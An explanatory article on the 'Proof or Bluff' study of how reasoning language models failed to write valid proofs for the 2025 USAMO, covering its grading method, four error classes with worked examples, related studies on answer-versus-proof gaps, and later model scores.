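# How language models' proofs failed in "Proof or Bluff"

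## What the study tested and how it recorded errors

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested how well large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write mathematical proofs. The eight researchers, from ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, gave the models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students. People with olympiad experience marked the solutions by hand and noted where each failed proof first went wrong. The first models failed almost completely. Those scores are now out of date, since GPT-5.5 reached 98% on the 2026 olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research group. But the record of errors is still one of the more careful studies of how an argument can resemble a proof without being one.

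All the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before replying, in text that the user often never sees. By early 2025 such models were scoring close to the best human contestants in some mathematics competitions, but those competitions asked only for final answers.

### Answers and proofs

A final-answer problem asks for a number or an expression, and graders check only that answer. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), organized by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), consists entirely of such problems. Contestants have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

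A computer can mark this kind of contest. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project of the same name in which the model puts its answer in a marked box, a program reads it, and algebra software checks whether it equals the correct value. The reasoning isn't marked, so a correct answer guessed from a pattern in a few small cases earns the same mark as one reached by a sound derivation.

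The answer to a proof problem is a written argument in which every step follows from the given information or from something already established. The USAMO has six proof problems over two days, each worth 7 points, for a total of 42. The MAA invites top scorers on the AIME to take the USAMO.

In four of the six problems in 2025, contestants had to prove a stated result. Problems 3 and 5 used the wording "determine, with proof", so contestants had to find the answer and then justify it. Problem 5 was to find every k such that, for all positive n, the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to a multiple of n + 1. The answer is all even k. Ruling out odd k takes one line, since for n = 2 the sum is 2 + 2^k, which is not divisible by 3 when k is odd. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, and someone who had only guessed the answer from examples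 would not have started on it.

### Why the problems had to be new

Old contest problems are published online with their solutions, so a model may simply reproduce a solution it saw in training. Balunović and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to correct for any change in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 contest than expected from the human results. For QwQ-Preview-32B, the excess was about 40 points.

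The 2025 USAMO took place on 19 and 20 March, according to the *2025 USAMO* page on the website of Art of Problem Solving, a large community for competition mathematics. Petrov and colleagues ran their first models within hours of the problems' release. Models finished before the release could not have been trained on published solutions. In theory a company could have updated its model between the contest and the test, but Balunović and colleagues point out that training takes far longer than the few hours or days available.

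That rules out memorized solutions to these exact problems, but similar ones could still have helped. Balunović and colleagues searched the web for problems similar to the 30 on the 2025 AIME and found that 8, mostly easier ones, had appeared before in a similar form. They describe no such search for the USAMO.

The protection against exposure to the solutions also covers only models that existed when the problems came out. Petrov's team later added newer models. The highest scorer in the last version of the study was a May 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, which came out about two months after the problems. Exposure to the solutions would raise a model's score, so it cannot explain why a model did badly, but possible exposure makes it risky to rank a newer model above an older one.

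### How the graders marked

Each model attempted each problem four times, which gives 24 solutions per model. The prompt asked for a detailed proof with every step included. The researchers then removed the model's name and "thought trace" (the working that comes before the reply) from each solution and converted the rest to a PDF.

The four graders had all been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or had reached the final stage of selection for it. Before the real marking began, they practised on three problems from the 2024 USAMO and cleared up some misunderstandings. Each grader took three problems, and the same two graders independently marked every model's solutions to a given problem. This helps more with comparing models on one problem than with comparing different problems, which may have had different graders.

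The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so the team wrote its own. The graders started from solutions posted on the Art of Problem Solving forums and in similar communities, which they checked first. A solution that took a different approach could still earn points.

Petrov and colleagues print the scheme for Problem 1 in full. The problem is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough. For example, if n = 11 and k = 3, then n^k is 1331 and the base is 22. Since 1331 = 2 × 22² + 16 × 22 + 11, the digits are 2, 16 and 11.

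| Step | Points | What the solution has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for a digit | 1 | Express the digit in position i as n^k / (2n)^i, rounded down, modulo 2n |
| Interchange | 3 | Swap the order of rounding down and taking the remainder |
| Bound | 2 | Show that the digit is at least n / 2^i, rounded down |
| Finish | 1 | Choose a large enough N, having proved that n^k has at most k digits |

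Positions are numbered from the right, starting at 0. The first step is close to the definition of a digit. It doesn't help by itself, because a remainder modulo 2n can be any integer from 0 to 2n − 1, and the formula doesn't rule out values at or near 0.

The interchange fixes that, which is presumably why it is worth three of the seven points. It shows that the digit equals r / (2n)^i rounded down, where r is the remainder when n^k is divided by (2n)^(i+1). Since n^(i+1) divides both n^k and (2n)^(i+1), it also divides r. And r is not zero, because n^k is odd and (2n)^(i+1) is even. So r is at least n^(i+1), and the digit is at least n / 2^i rounded down. In the example, this gives lower bounds of 2, 5 and 11 for the digits 2, 16 and 11.

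The last step of the proof limits the number of digits. Since n^k is smaller than (2n)^k, it has at most k digits in base 2n, so the position i never exceeds k − 1 and any odd n above 2^(k−1) × (d + 1) works. A solution that names a correct N but doesn't state this limit loses the last point in the scheme. A contestant might think the limit too obvious to write down, but without it i could grow and the lower bound would shrink toward zero. Checking that n = 11 works earns nothing under any of the four headings.

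### The scores, version by version

The first version of the study, in March 2025, covered six models: OpenAI's o1-pro and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, Google's Flash-Thinking, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. All six scored below 5%, or about 2 points out of 42. The researchers then added xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives average scores from that eight-model version and, where Balunović and colleagues report it, each model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME.

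| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | USAMO total (of 42) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 49.2 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 65.8 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 48.3 to 86.7, by effort setting |

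A later version of the paper, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, covered eleven models. A May 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with a slightly revised 10.3. Petrov and colleagues could therefore still write in the workshop abstract that no model exceeded 30%. They also wrote that most stayed below 5%. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, MathArena stopped grading solutions to the 2025 USAMO in June 2025.

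The best model scored below the median contestant, whose score Balunović and colleagues put at 15 points, and below the 14-point threshold for an honorable mention given in MAA's *2025 USAMO Awardees* (2025).

In the eight-model version, Problem 1 and Problem 4, the geometry question, supplied roughly 18 of the 21 points in the sum of all the models' averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned at least 6 of 7 points in six of its 24 attempts. Among nearly 175 solutions from the other seven models, the graders found one perfect proof, by Grok 3 on Problem 1. That proof earned 7 of the about 8 points Grok 3 collected over all its attempts.

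The numbers are so small that the order of the bottom seven models means very little. Spending more didn't help, since o1-pro and QwQ had the same average score even though the full set of runs cost about $203 for o1-pro and 42 cents for QwQ.

The gap between the last two columns is large. The May release of DeepSeek-R1 shows a similar gap, scoring 89.2% on the AIME and 30% on the USAMO. But the two contests differ in difficulty as well as in form, since the USAMO is for students who have already done well on the AIME. Separating the models' trouble with harder mathematics from their trouble with writing proofs therefore requires looking at their errors as well as their scores.

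### One label for each failed proof

Besides giving points, the graders recorded the failure mode, which Petrov and colleagues define as the first incorrect or inadequately explained step in a solution. They sorted these steps into four classes: logic, assumption, creativity, and algebra or arithmetic.

Stopping at the first error is sensible because much of what follows a false step may depend on it, and counting every consequence as a new mistake would make long solutions look worse than short ones. But the rule also leaves out later errors that are unrelated to the first. If a solution to Problem 1 makes the interchange without justification in its third line and gets a power of 2 wrong in its tenth, the graders record only the logic error. The number of algebra errors is therefore a minimum. Mistakes that tend to come early, such as choosing a hopeless strategy, are more likely to be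 counted.

The definition also treats both a false step and a true step with too little explanation as the point where a proof fails, and either can determine the proof's label. A reader would need to see the solution to know whether the model had made a mistake or had only left something out. The label also doesn't measure how much of the solution was good, because the graders awarded points for partial progress separately.

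Graders received the solutions without the thought traces, according to Petrov and colleagues' description of the method, although both the original and workshop abstracts describe an analysis of "reasoning traces". The labels therefore describe the finished text. This matters most for creativity errors, because a model may have tried a better strategy in its working and dropped it, and a grader who saw only the final solution could not know.

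Five of the eleven models were not fully anonymous, because the team tested them after the first round of grading. They include the two leading models, the May DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Knowing the model could make a grader more generous or more severe, and we can't tell which. A detailed marking scheme limits this effect more for points than for error labels, because graders have only four short definitions for the labels.

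Two graders marked every solution, but Petrov and colleagues do not report how often the graders agreed, on either points or labels. The score table shows signs of small disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.1 on Problem 3 across eight marks, from four attempts with two graders each. If the graders gave whole points, one of them must have given a single point to a solution to which the other gave none, a trivial difference on a 7-point scale. The published chart of error classes cannot be checked this way, and two competent people could easily disagree about whether an unsupported claim is a leap in logic or an unproven assumption. Large differences between the classes would probably remain if other graders assigned the labels, but small ones might not.

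## The four classes of error

Petrov and colleagues report that logic errors were the most common kind of first error in the models' solutions, while most models were good at algebra and arithmetic. They give one example of each of their four classes, each from a different problem.

### Logic errors

A logic error is a fallacy or an unjustified leap between steps. The example is from Claude 3.7's work on Problem 2, which concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

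The usual approach is to assume that all the roots are real and look for a contradiction. Each choice of k roots gives a divisor of degree k, the product of the factors (x − r) for those roots. Finding one such divisor with no zero coefficient gives the contradiction.

Claude 3.7 fixed k − 1 of the roots and considered the candidates for the last one, of which there are always at least two. Apart from signs, each coefficient of the full product is T_j + s × T_(j−1), where s is the last root and the T's come from the fixed roots, starting with T_0 = 1. If two candidates make the same coefficient zero, subtracting one equation from the other gives T_(j−1) = 0. "Continuing this logic", the model wrote, all the T's would be zero, which is impossible because T_0 is 1. It concluded that some choice of last root makes every coefficient nonzero.

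Petrov and colleagues describe the mistake as generalizing from a proof for one index j to every j, but the proof has two gaps, the first of which can be repaired. If T_(j−1) is zero, so is T_j, and the product for the fixed roots has two adjacent zero coefficients. That can't happen when the roots are real and distinct. Differentiating the product enough times would give a polynomial with a double root at 0, but the derivatives of a polynomial with distinct real roots also have distinct real roots.

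So two candidates never fail at the same coefficient, but they can still fail at different ones, which is why the argument is invalid. For example, when k = 3 and P has the roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, there are four ways to choose three of them.

| Roots chosen | Product | Missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, −3 | x³ − 7x + 6 | x² |
| 1, 2, −2/3 | x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3 | x |
| 1, −3, −2/3 | x³ + (8/3)x² − (5/3)x − 2 | none |
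| 2, −3, −2/3 | x³ + (5/3)x² − (16/3)x − 4 | none |

If the fixed roots are 1 and 2, both candidates for the last root fail. The theorem still holds because the other two rows have no missing term, but Claude 3.7's argument would never have reached those rows.

Claude 3.7 had most of the final step of a correct proof but lacked the counting argument that makes it work. Any k + 1 of the roots give k + 1 products, each leaving out one root. The first and last coefficients of a product are never zero, so a zero can appear in only k − 1 places. If every product had a zero coefficient, two of them would have it in the same place. Those two products share all but one of their roots, so the subtraction argument applies and gives a contradiction. Claude 3.7 averaged half a point out of 7 on Problem 2.

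The class also includes skipped steps. Petrov and colleagues single out o3-mini, which often called essential steps "trivial" even when the proof depended on them. The prompt included a warning that models would lose marks for skipping important steps. Some of the skipped steps may well have been true, unlike Claude 3.7's inference.

### Assumption errors

An assumption error is the use of an unproven or false premise on which later steps depend. Petrov and colleagues found many on Problem 4, the geometry question. In an acute triangle ABC, the altitudes meet at H, F is the foot of the altitude from C, and P is the reflection of H across line BC. The circle through A, F and P crosses line BC at X and Y, and contestants have to prove that C is the midpoint of XY.

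In the printed example, o3-mini's argument works only if C lies outside that circle. The model never stated this assumption, so a grader had to infer it from the later steps. The assumption is false because it contradicts the statement the model was trying to prove. That statement makes C the midpoint of the chord XY, and the midpoint of a chord is always inside the circle.

A quick sketch would have exposed the mistake. For example, with A at (0, 2), B at (−2, 0) and C at (1, 0), the circle has center (1, 1/2) and radius about 1.8, but C is only half a unit from the center.

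This kind of error is easy to make in geometry proofs, because the relative positions of points often look obvious and a formula can hold for one arrangement but not another. Human contestants make the same mistake, though they usually have a diagram.

### Algebra and arithmetic errors

The third example is a miscalculation by DeepSeek-R1 on Problem 5, which is about powers of the numbers in Pascal's triangle. While testing k = 4, the model reported that the sum of the fourth powers in row n was divisible by n + 1 for every n up to 6. Row 7 is 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7, 1, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the sum of its fourth powers as 1,894,391. Since this is not a multiple of 8, the model ruled out k = 4.

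The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377, so k = 4 passes the test. The model's figure could not have been right, because every number in the row appears twice, which makes the total even, and the two copies of 35⁴ alone come to just over 3 million.

The rest of the reasoning is sound, because a single value of n for which divisibility fails would exclude k = 4. The arithmetic error alone made the answer to the whole problem wrong.

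Petrov and colleagues found such errors notably more often in DeepSeek-R1's solutions than in the other models' solutions. The other models generally handled long symbolic calculations well without outside software. In *Grok 4's Math Capabilities*, Epoch AI describes a similar strength in a later xAI model. Grok 4 was good at involved computations and solved one competition problem with coordinate geometry and calculus, while the human reference solution was much more conceptual. Epoch AI calls this "grind it out" style typical of language models.

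### Creativity errors

The paper defines a creativity error as a fundamentally wrong strategy "due to the inability to identify the correct approach". The example is Problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob. Alice chooses two points P and Q and a set S of points in the plane. Bob then places infinitely many cities, all more than one unit apart and no three in a line. Two cities A and B get a road if, for every other city C, some point R in S makes triangle PQR the same shape as triangle ABC, with P and Q corresponding to A and B in either order. Alice wins if the roads connect all the cities and never cross.

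Most of the models, including o3-mini, argued that Bob wins, but Alice does. She can take S to be all the points outside the circle with diameter PQ. Two cities then get a road exactly when no third city lies in or on the circle whose diameter is the segment between them.

The proof that this works takes only a few lines. Suppose two roads cross. Their four endpoints form a quadrilateral with at least one angle of 90° or more. The city at that corner lies in or on the circle drawn on the opposite diagonal, so that diagonal can't be a road, which is a contradiction. Now suppose that no road joins A and B. Then some city C lies in or on their circle, and AC and CB are both shorter than AB. If either of these isn't a road, it can be replaced in the same way. Because cities are more than one unit apart, the square of the length drops by more than 1 with each replacement, so the process must stop,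 leaving a route made entirely of roads.

The correct solution depends entirely on thinking of that circle, so "creativity" is a natural name for what the models lacked. But the label combines a description of the models' solutions with a guess about why they failed. Since Alice has a winning strategy, any argument that Bob wins must contain a false step or an unsupported premise. A grader who looked for that flaw could have classified the same solution under logic or assumption.

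Petrov and colleagues have some evidence for the guess. Models often used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a problem. Flash-Thinking was an exception. It tried several strategies within a single solution but explored none of them far. On Problem 6, which is about dividing cupcakes fairly, it moved between network flows and Hall's marriage theorem, a result about when everyone can be paired with an acceptable partner. At one point it needed to show that a number was large enough but showed only that it was not too large.

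Repeating an approach is weak evidence that a model can't find another, though. A model's four attempts at the same prompt are likely to resemble each other even if it could. A better test would try to draw a particular useful idea out of the model.

Greg Burnham did this with Problem 2 and reported the results in *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a post in his newsletter, Lemmata. He was interested in the first step of the most common human solution, which reduces the problem to the case n = k + 1. If P has more than k + 1 real roots, a contestant can keep any k + 1 of them and form a smaller polynomial with just those roots. Every divisor of the smaller polynomial also divides P, so the smaller polynomial still meets the problem's conditions. The correct proof above uses the same step when it picks k + 1 roots.

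None of the models on MathArena took this step. Burnham sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high dozens more times without seeing it. He then asked those two models and o3 to list as many observations and simplifications as they could, without trying to solve the problem. They listed many, but never this one. Yet when he asked o4-mini-high directly whether the step made sense, it correctly explained why it did.

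So the model could follow the idea but did not come up with it, which fits the second half of the paper's definition. The name fits less well, because Burnham considers the step standard, one that students see all the time in algebra and analysis courses. He suspects that the models simply had little direct training in writing proofs, because developers rewarded them for short answers that a computer could check.

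He also admits that he may be underestimating how hard it is to see why the step is useful before knowing the rest of the solution, and that a better prompt or more samples might have produced it. Both doubts are reasonable, but his result still suggests that "creativity" is a poor diagnosis for at least some of these failures, since more practice with routine proof techniques might fix them.

### Overlaps and a finer classification

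Logic errors and assumption errors are also hard to tell apart. Claude 3.7's claim that some last root always works could be either, because it doesn't follow from the lines before it and the lines after it rely on it without proof. If o3-mini had written "clearly C lies outside the circle", a grader might have called that a logic error as well. Only DeepSeek-R1's wrong sum clearly belongs to one class. The finding that the models reasoned worse than they calculated is therefore much more reliable than the finding that logic errors outnumbered assumption errors.

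Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, object that the four classes are too broad and that the evidence comes from only six problems. The second objection is fair, even though those six problems produced more than 200 solutions, because one hard problem can lead many models to make the same mistake. Their own collection, RFMDataset, has 200 proof problems, of which 52 are at junior high school level, 88 at senior high school level and 60 from undergraduate courses. Ten models attempted each problem once. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the proofs and sorted the errors into ten types, with an extra category for anything else. One proof could receive several labels.

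| Error type | What goes wrong | Average share of failed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | An essential part is missing | 54% |
| Logic violation | A step breaks a rule of logic or algebra | 44% |
| Vague argument | Intuition or the word "obvious" replaces a reason | 32% |
| Hidden assumption | A theorem or operation is used without its conditions | 28% |
| Invalid construction | An object cannot exist or lacks a required property | 8% |
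| Overgeneralization | A few cases stand in for all of them | 7% |
| Boundary neglect | Endpoints or extreme cases are ignored | 7% |
| Circular reasoning | The conclusion serves as a premise | 5% |
| Transformation error | The proof is of a different or weaker statement | 3% |
| Wrong division | The cases overlap or miss a possibility | 1% |
| Others | Anything else | 13% |

The shares add up to about 200%, so a failed proof received about two labels on average. These shares can't be compared directly with the first-error labels from the olympiad, where each failed proof has only one label.

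The finer scheme separates some errors that the olympiad graders grouped together. Under it, calling a crucial step "trivial" would be a vague argument, while Claude 3.7's inference would be a logic violation or an overgeneralization. It also merges some errors that the graders separated, since a logic violation can be a breach of algebraic rules. None of its ten types corresponds to creativity. A hopeless strategy would show up only through the false or missing steps it led to, which keeps the classification closer to what a reader can see in the text.

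The same few types of error dominate for nearly every model, and Guo and colleagues call the patterns "strikingly similar", but the proportions differ considerably. Among failed proofs, 82% of those by Alibaba's Qwen3 were incomplete, compared with 30% for OpenAI's o3. Logic violations ranged from 29% for a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 71% for o4-mini.

The judge was itself a language model. Human experts checked 240 of its verdicts and mostly agreed, with a correlation of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they checked only whether each proof was correct, not which types of error it contained. Where they disagreed, the judge was usually too strict. It sometimes marked a proof as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem without proving it, even when the proof applied the theorem correctly. The largest category therefore includes some arguments that a mathematician would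 accept.

The study also tested whether three models would do better if asked to check their work step by step, to argue rigorously and prove any less familiar theorem they used, or to do both. The best of these prompts raised the share of problems solved from 24.5% to 29% for ByteDance's Doubao, from 21% to 24.5% for o4-mini, and from 37% to 37.5% (one more proof out of 200 problems) for the May version of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the other prompts made the results slightly worse. If most of the errors had been careless omissions, asking for more care should have removed more of them.

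## Small cases, boxed answers and the gap between an answer and a proof

Petrov and colleagues' graders also noted habits that recurred in many of the solutions. Two of these, generalizing from a few cases and boxing a final answer, do little harm in a contest that asks only for answers.

### Overgeneralization

Overgeneralization is asserting without proof that a pattern seen in a few cases holds in every case. It can lead to a correct answer, as Problem 5 shows. The task is to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle, divided by n + 1, is a whole number for every n. The table gives the result of this division for some small values of k and n.

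| k | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 | 16/5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 10/3 | 14 | 346/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 41 | 362 |
| 5 | 1 | 34/3 | 122 | 9826/5 |
| 6 | 1 | 22 | 365 | 10,970 |

Every odd k, including those in the table, fails at n = 2 because 2 + 2^k is never a multiple of 3 when k is odd. The n = 2 case is therefore enough to settle the problem for odd k.

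The table also suggests, correctly, that every even k works. Adding more entries could never prove this, because each k has infinitely many n to check, so a proof needs a general argument.

Row 7 of the triangle (1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7, 1) illustrates a step of the general proof. Here n + 1 is 8, and subtracting the nearest multiple of 8 from each number leaves 1, −1, −3, 3, 3, −3, −1, 1. Apart from the signs, this is row 3 (1, 3, 3, 1) with every number written twice. Even powers remove the signs, so the sum of those powers for row 7 differs from twice the row 3 sum by a multiple of 8. In the same way, the row 3 sum differs from twice the row 1 sum by a multiple of 4. The row 1 sum is 2, so the row 3 sum is a multiple of 4 and the row 7 sum is a multiple of 8. The general proof repeats this step for every prime factor p of n + 1, with each number written p times instead of twice.

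The guess from small cases happens to be right on Problem 5, but the same approach gives a wrong answer on Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants had to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Grids with sides of 1, 2 and 3 need 0, 2 and 4 tiles, which suggests 2n − 2 tiles for an n × n grid, or 4048 for the full grid. But five tiles are enough for a 4 × 4 grid, with a 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four dominoes around it, and the answer for the full grid is 2112. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes 4048 as the naive guess and reports that no language model found the right answer.

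Petrov and colleagues' example comes from Flash-Thinking's work on Problem 2, where the task is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. The model assumed that all the roots were real, chose 1, 2, ..., n as the roots, and looked at the divisor (x − 1)(x − 2)...(x − k). Apart from alternating signs, each coefficient of this divisor is a sum of products of positive numbers, so none of them is zero, which contradicts the problem's condition. From this one case, the model concluded that no polynomial with only real roots could meet the condition.

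This argument covers every n and k but only one choice of roots, so it is more a special case than a small one. It would work for any positive roots. When the roots have both signs, a coefficient can be zero, as the x² coefficient is for the roots 1, 2 and −3. Flash-Thinking's choice of roots therefore avoided the only hard part of the problem. A grader could just as well have called the final step, from one polynomial to all of them, a logic error.

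### Boxed answers and the training hypothesis

Developers who train models on final-answer problems typically ask for a boxed answer, as MathArena does in its tests. The prompt for the olympiad problems had no such instruction and included a warning that merely stating the result would not be enough. Many models boxed something anyway, and Gemini 2.5 Pro boxed an entire proof. Problem 6 was to prove that a fair division of cupcakes exists, and Flash-Thinking ended a failed attempt at it with the final answer "Yes".

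On Problem 5, QwQ correctly concluded that the solution was all even k. It then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer and that "the minimal solution is typically expected", so it boxed the number 2. It added that, strictly speaking, the answer was all even integers. QwQ averaged 0.0 out of 7 on this problem. The box probably had little effect on the score, because an attempt with a substantial part of the proof for even k should have earned some points regardless of the boxed answer.

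Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxed answers to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. They specifically mention GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method DeepSeek published in 2024. In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem and each solution receives a score. The algorithm then makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

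When a model is trained on math problems, a program usually scores only the boxed answer, but the training changes how the model writes the whole solution, including the argument. Nothing penalizes a correct guess based on a table of small cases, so if guessing reached the right answer more often than attempting a proof, training would favor guessing. The model could then also guess on problems that require a proof.

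This account is plausible, but Petrov and colleagues observed the habits without testing their cause. They did not train any models, and most of the developers have published little about how they trained theirs. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for valid proofs.

The boxed answers are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Few people would answer "Yes" to a request for a proof, and nothing in the prompt called for it, so the habit almost certainly comes from training. Overgeneralizing from small cases is weaker evidence, since students do it too and models could have picked it up from ordinary text. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri et al., 2025) offers a similar conjecture about a different fault, the invention of false theorems, but does not test it either.

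If the hypothesis is right, the problem is what developers reward, not GRPO itself. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small model to judge proofs, basing the reward on human verdicts. The model's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. The experiment shows that GRPO also works when the reward depends on whether an argument is valid, though the model was trained to judge proofs, not to write them.

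### Answers and proofs on the same problems

The models may have scored low on the 2025 USAMO because its problems are harder than the AIME's, or because justifying an answer is a separate skill from finding one. Checking both the answer and the argument on the same problems removes the difference in difficulty.

Some gap is bound to appear even then. A valid solution to a final-answer problem includes the right answer, so a model can't have more valid solutions than right answers. It is more informative if two models find the same number of right answers but can justify different numbers of them.

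Dekoninck and colleagues found such a difference when they prompted models to write full solutions to 112 final-answer problems from MathArena, all from 2025. Human judges with olympiad experience then checked the arguments in the solutions that reached the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only about 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof.

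Errors by the judges are unlikely to explain this. About a tenth of the over 5,000 proofs in the whole collection had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time.

The result supports both explanations. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 can't come from the difficulty of the problems, so justifying answers is at least partly separate from finding them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from the AIME to the USAMO was far larger than 8%, so harder problems probably caused most of its trouble with the USAMO. However, on many final-answer problems, the calculation that produces the answer is already most of the proof, which is rarely true at the USAMO.

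Two other studies from 2025 found much larger losses. Mahdavi and colleagues used 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, from which each year's six problems are chosen. Seven evaluators marked solutions by five models. Each evaluator was a former national olympiad medalist or had, or was working toward, a relevant doctorate. For problems with a definite answer, they recorded whether the answer was right and whether the solution was correct.

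*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) turns inequalities into questions with checkable answers. In some, the solver must find the best constant, such as the largest C for which a + b is always at least C√(ab) when a and b are positive, which is 2. In others, the solver must choose the sign, such as ≤ or ≥, that belongs between two expressions. IMO-level medalists wrote 200 new problems. One language-model judge checked each answer, and four others checked the steps for particular faults. A solution had to pass all five checks.

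Three models appear in both studies. For the shortlist problems, the third column is the share of answers that were right multiplied by the share of those right answers that came with a correct solution.

| Model | Shortlist: right answer (%) | Shortlist: answer and solution correct (%) | Inequalities: right answer (%) | Inequalities: all checks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2 | 0 | 49.5 | 5.0 |
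| o1 | 30.8 | 3.9 | 62.5 | 8.0 |
| o3-mini | 48.3 | 6.9 | 62.5 | 9.5 |

The largest fall among the 29 models that Sheng and colleagues tested was Grok 3 mini's, from 71.5% to 6.0%.

Both studies probably exaggerate the gap. The shortlist problems had been public for years, so a model could have remembered an answer without the proof. The sample was also small. The percentages for o1 would fit 8 right answers to 26 problems, only one of them with a correct solution. The inequality problems were new, but grading was all-or-nothing, so replacing √2 with 1.414 partway through a derivation was enough to fail. The judge for calculation errors agreed with human labels only 71% of the time. On the problems that asked for a sign, always choosing the most common option would have been right 26% of the time.

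Sheng and colleagues also limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) by default. Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 7% of the answers under this limit, presumably because it ran out of tokens. A higher limit helped some models but not all. The share of o3's solutions that passed every check rose from 21% and leveled off at about 31%, while o1 stayed at 8% from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens.

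The faults in the steps resemble those in the olympiad solutions. On average, the judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of solutions but miscalculations in only 6.8%. They also flagged 59.7% for drawing a general conclusion from particular numbers, for example by declaring an inequality true because it holds for 1, 2 and 3. In Guo and colleagues' collection of proof problems, only about 7% of failed proofs overgeneralized. The judges and models differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the kind of problem probably explains some of the difference too.

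Mahdavi and colleagues saw the same tendency within a single study. Proof by example and trial and error were more common on problems that asked for an answer, while invented facts and unsupported proposals were more common on the rest. This makes sense, because a solver can guess an unknown constant from a few test values. If the problem already states the result, testing values adds nothing new to write down, so a model that lacks a proof has to write something else.

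### Newer models

The strongest models soon did much better. At the IMO in July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and, according to Epoch AI, left no logical gaps. They had only one submission each. Epoch AI considered the five problems no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and saw the models' reliability as the achievement.

By May 2026, a good score on the USAMO was no longer unusual. The table gives results from *Beyond Benchmarks* for final-answer competitions and the 2026 USAMO.

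| Model | Final-answer problems (%) | USAMO 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 |

Several language models marked the USAMO solutions, and the MathArena team then reviewed every one. The review changed the scores very little. Claude Opus 4.6's score, for instance, rose from 46.4% to 47.0%.

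The two columns come from different problems, so the difference between them means little. GPT-5.5 did better on proofs than on answers partly because the final-answer problems include the Apex set, whose problems the MathArena team chose because every model it tried in August 2025 had failed them. On the 2026 AIME, which also asks for final answers, GPT-5.5 scored 97%.

Models with similar answer scores can differ much more on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found slightly more answers than GPT-5.4 but scored 21 percentage points lower on the USAMO. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro were about 2 points apart on answers and 14 apart on proofs. The MathArena team warns that contests this small can't rank models reliably, and 14 points is less than one problem out of six. Still, Dekoninck and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier on a larger set of problems.

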